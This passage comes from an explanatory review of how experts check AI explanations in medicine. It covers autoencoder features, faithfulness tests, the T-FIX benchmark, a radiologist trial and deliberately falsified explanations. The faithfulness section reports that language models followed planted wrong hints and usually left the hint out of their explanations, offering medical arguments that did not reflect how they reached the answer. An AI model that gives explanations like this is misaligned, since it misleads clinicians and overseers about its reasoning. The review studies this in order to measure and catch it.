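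Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later found more stability when they trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. A smaller group of features almost never reappeared. These unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the model's activity in every run, but each autoencoder divided it differently.

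Developers could therefore train several autoencoders and ask experts to start with the features that recur. Basing the names on experts' drawings also seems to help. Across seven training runs in the prostate study, three of them with newly trained autoencoders, the AUC for five of the six structures changed by less than 0.01. The AUC for the sixth, comedonecrosis, ranged from 0.72 to 0.86.

### How many features have experts checked?

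Many medical studies of sparse autoencoders involve no expert review. For example, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the 100 most consistent features for each of two networks that process CT and MRI scans. A second copy of the language model then received each feature's images with five descriptions, and it ranked the correct description first for 83 features of one network and 70 of the other. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

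*MedConcept* (2026) matches each feature to the closest term in a medical vocabulary. It describes comparison by medical professionals as costly, prone to observer bias and hard to scale. However, automatic matching can give a medical name to a feature that responds to something else, such as the type of scanner.

| Study | Features | Features in a human review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical search | 3,072 | 30 (1.0%) | Five clinicians |
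| DECODE | 16,384 | 233 (1.4%) | Three interpretability researchers |
| CT and MRI | Up to 8,192 per network | None | – |
| Prostate grading | 2,048 | None | – |
| Prostate relapse (Witte and colleagues) | 3,840 | None | – |

At 80 seconds per feature, one person would need about 68 hours to review the medical search features and 360 hours to review DECODE's. A panel of five clinicians would need 340 person-hours for the search features, compared with about 10 for an additive model with 68 functions. Doctors might also be slower than the DECODE experts, who already knew how such features behave.

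Developers could shorten the review by first removing features that indicate which scanner produced an image. Witte and colleagues ranked their 3,840 features by how strongly each indicated the second of two scanners, then removed the top 3,500. On images from those two scanners, the remaining 340 features predicted whether prostate cancer would return almost as well as the full set (AUC 0.692 versus 0.693). On images prepared or scanned in other ways, removing the features raised the AUC from 0.609 to 0.622, although results varied widely between these sets of images.

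A pathologist could review 340 features in less than eight hours. But the ranking ran from the strongest signs of the second scanner to the strongest signs of the first, so the features left at the end best identify the first scanner. Some may still describe the tumour, and Witte and colleagues propose narrowing the list further for pathologists to evaluate.

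## Experts judging explanations written by language models

Written explanations are the easiest kind for experts to read. Any doctor can read a paragraph without the training a pathologist would need to review a network's internal features. But written explanations are also the hardest to verify, because a language model generates them in the same way as any other text. Every sentence can be medically correct without describing how the model reached its answer.

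Sometimes the model that made the prediction also writes the explanation. In other systems, a language model puts the output of a separate explanation method into words, as in the dementia forecasts that *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) studies. The method may then misdescribe the predictive model, and the language model may also misdescribe the method's output.

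### Do the stated reasons affect the answer?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they test faithfulness through indirect measures. A common test is to remove a stated reason from the question and ask again to see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used this test with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, and only about 10% of the reasoning steps changed the answer when removed. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six other models on 150 questions and found that 23.3% of the cited medical concepts changed the answer when removed.

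These low figures don't prove that the models didn't use the other reasons. If two findings each point to the same diagnosis, removing either one will leave the answer unchanged. The test can also err in the other direction, because a model whose answer is unstable may change it whatever the researchers remove. This may partly explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed wrong answers more often than right ones (40% against 21%).

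When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of cases. A physician who read only the explanation would usually find a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

### How T-FIX scores an explanation

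*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) measures "expert alignment", which is how far an explanation's claims reflect the evidence and reasoning that experts consider relevant. This is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The benchmark covers seven tasks, including predicting sepsis, classifying exploding stars and rating the politeness of a message.

Experts first agree on criteria for each task. OpenAI's o3 drafted the criteria from published research, and then five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists removed, added and revised items, leaving about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. This may mean the drafts were good, but experts may also find it easier to accept a sensible list than to notice what is missing.

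A language model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation in four stages:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims and merge any repeats.
2. Reject claims that the case data do not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, gather the related claims and rate the group's match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. Give each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, and average over all the claims, counting rejected ones as 0.

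In symbols, for an explanation with n claims,

score = (1/n) Σ (highest group score for claim i)

Suppose a model predicts sepsis and gives five reasons. The explanation here is invented, but the criteria come from the paper.

| Claim | Criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's temperature is 39.1 °C | At least two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| The heart rate is 112 | At least two signs of inflammation | 1 |
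| Advanced age is a risk factor | Aged 65 or over | 0.5 |
| The platelet count is raised | Worsening organ function | 0 |
| The patient looks distressed | Rejected, because the records do not mention it | 0 |

The total is 2.5, so the score is 2.5 / 5 = 0.50. The first two claims earn full marks only together, because the criterion requires two signs. The heart rate might also partly match a criterion about the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure, but it keeps the higher score. The third claim gets half because it doesn't give the patient's age. The fourth gets nothing because low platelets, not high ones, suggest organ failure.

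If the model had left out the last two claims, the score would have risen to 0.83 with no change in the prediction or the calculation behind it. None of the four stages tests what the model computes. A pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as lowering risk could score 1 if its explanation never mentioned asthma.

The criteria can also reward explanations that cite a doubtful pattern. One sepsis criterion gives credit for citing early antibiotics or blood cultures, because they show that a clinician suspects a serious infection. But the benchmark's definition of sepsis also uses antibiotics and blood cultures as evidence of infection. A model that relied on them would partly be using clinicians' suspicions to make its predictions, but its explanation would still score well.

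### Who checked the scores

Six annotators checked GPT-5-mini's work on 35 explanations, five from each task, with two annotators per explanation. The annotators were PhD students in machine learning and co-authors of the paper, and the experts had trained them for this check.

| Stage | Items checked | Accuracy | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 35 explanations | 94.3% | 0.72 |
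| Rejecting and grouping claims | 295 claims | 87.1% | 0.40 |
| Scoring against criteria | 211 claims | 92.3% | 0.41 |

The accuracy figures count partly correct work as half correct. The annotators also saw GPT-5-mini's output before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Sepsis had the lowest scoring accuracy (89.4%) and the lowest kappa (0.35) of the seven tasks.

The domain experts separately reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and discussed the scores. Havaldar and colleagues report that the experts largely agreed with the labels, but give no count. Heart specialists objected that the system had treated 30 as an advanced age. Sepsis experts pointed out that a risk factor for sepsis is not the same as a sign of it, and that doctors reason more flexibly than a checklist allows.

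### Good explanations for wrong answers

The researchers scored explanations from six models available in January 2026, using four styles of prompt with each. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 on the cosmology and psychology tasks, but only from 0.30 to 0.56 on sepsis. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably raise scores.

An explanation's score was not consistently related to whether the answer was right. On exploding stars and similar objects, GPT-5-mini's explanations averaged 0.89 with the simplest prompt, though the model chose the right type of object only 19% of the time. An explanation can describe the features an astronomer would look at even when the answer is wrong.

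The score also depends on which language model is the judge. GPT-5-mini gave GPT-5.2's explanations of cosmological maps an average of 0.90, while two others gave the same explanations 0.75 and 0.65. The judges mostly agreed on which models were best and worst, so T-FIX is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether one explanation is good enough.

It does save experts a lot of time. Six models, four prompts and 700 cases produce 16,800 explanations, and those in the validation sample contained about eight claims each. One expert would take about 790 hours to judge every claim at the San Francisco clinicians' pace of 20 seconds per rule. The researchers spent about $1,500 on access to the language models.

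### Radiologists given three kinds of advice

T-FIX does not test whether explanations help experts make better decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for the same 20 patients, based on a short description and at least one scan per patient, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

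A control group of 24 radiologists had no AI advice. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), five ranked diagnoses with short reasons (30), or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23). The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over control (95% interval) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
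|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns come from separating correct explanations from incorrect ones.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They did better overall because they accepted more of the correct diagnoses and GPT-4 was correct more often in that format.

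The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. But this excluded the cases where advice made the most difference, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The trial therefore leaves some doubt about how much of the 12-point gain came from the explanation itself.

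The ranked list seems to have been the most misleading format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop considering other possibilities. The comparison between formats is imperfect because GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong for seven patients in the list format but for only four with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the seven may have been harder to diagnose. A radiologist could also have reached the same wrong diagnosis independently.

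Errors in the explanations made little difference to what the radiologists did. When shown step-by-step reasoning, they accepted 91% of correct diagnoses if the explanation was also correct and 94% if it was not. The published percentages imply that eight of the 16 correct diagnoses came with a faulty explanation. The trial recorded only the radiologists' own diagnoses, so they may have noticed the faults and accepted the model's diagnosis anyway, but their acceptance of a diagnosis clearly does not count as approval of the explanation.

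GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, so a similar trial would need more cases to test whether physicians catch its mistakes.

### False explanations made by swapping names

In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) deliberately created false explanations. In their system, a language model examines the cases that a simpler model predicts badly, then writes a formula to correct the errors and an explanation of the formula. One task was to use the amounts of the ingredients in a test-tube reaction to predict how much protein it would produce. The language model proposed that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, work better together, which is consistent with published biochemistry.

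The researchers then shuffled the ingredients' names but kept the numbers the same. In one run, the language model again explained its formula as NAD and spermidine working together, even though the columns with those names now held the amounts of folinic acid and HEPES, a substance that keeps acidity steady.

| Names the language model saw | Variation in yield explained |
|---|---|
| No correction (simpler model alone) | 41% |
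| Correct names | 65% |
| No meaningful names | 57% |
| Swapped names | 49% |

The correction improved the predictions even with swapped names, so a developer who checked only whether the formula worked would have had some reason to keep it and its false explanation.

Rezaei and Krishnan produced 100 corrections with swapped names and asked reviewers to flag those whose explanations were inconsistent with the real ingredients. Two non-experts flagged 80. The language models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged between 55 and 69.

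### Can language models replace the reviewers?

The number of flags alone is not enough to tell whether people are better at catching false explanations, because some flags may be wrong. In the researchers' original test, only three of five runs with swapped names produced an explanation that contradicted the real ingredients. If the same share applied to the larger set, 60 of the 100 explanations would be false, and at least 20 of the human raters' flags would be mistaken. A language model that flagged 62 could have caught all 60 false explanations or as few as 22. Rezaei and Krishnan acknowledge that the human raters may have flagged too many.

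To settle this, somebody would have to label every explanation as true or false. Five runs are also too few to estimate reliably how many explanations were false.

In a separate review of 230 items from the system, the human raters and the language models agreed on 85% of preferences. This suggests that language models can often predict which explanation people will prefer, but it is weak evidence that they can find false ones. An explanation with swapped names is just as easy to read. On the first ten, the language models' average plausibility rating fell from 3.9 to 2.4 out of 5, while their average readability rating fell only from 4.3 to 4.2.

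Using several language models as judges helps less than using several independent reviewers would, because the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text. The language model's task in T-FIX is easier because it compares each claim with criteria that experts have already approved. Experts still have to decide whether the criteria are right. Language models used to read risk curves have also missed faults and raised false alarms.

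Neither kind of reviewer in the swapped-name test was a biochemist, and Rezaei and Krishnan say that experts must still review the explanations before anyone uses the system in a new field. But a biochemist who saw only the sentence about NAD and spermidine would have had good reason to approve it, because its biochemistry is sound. The biochemist would also need to know what each column of the data really contained to find the fault.
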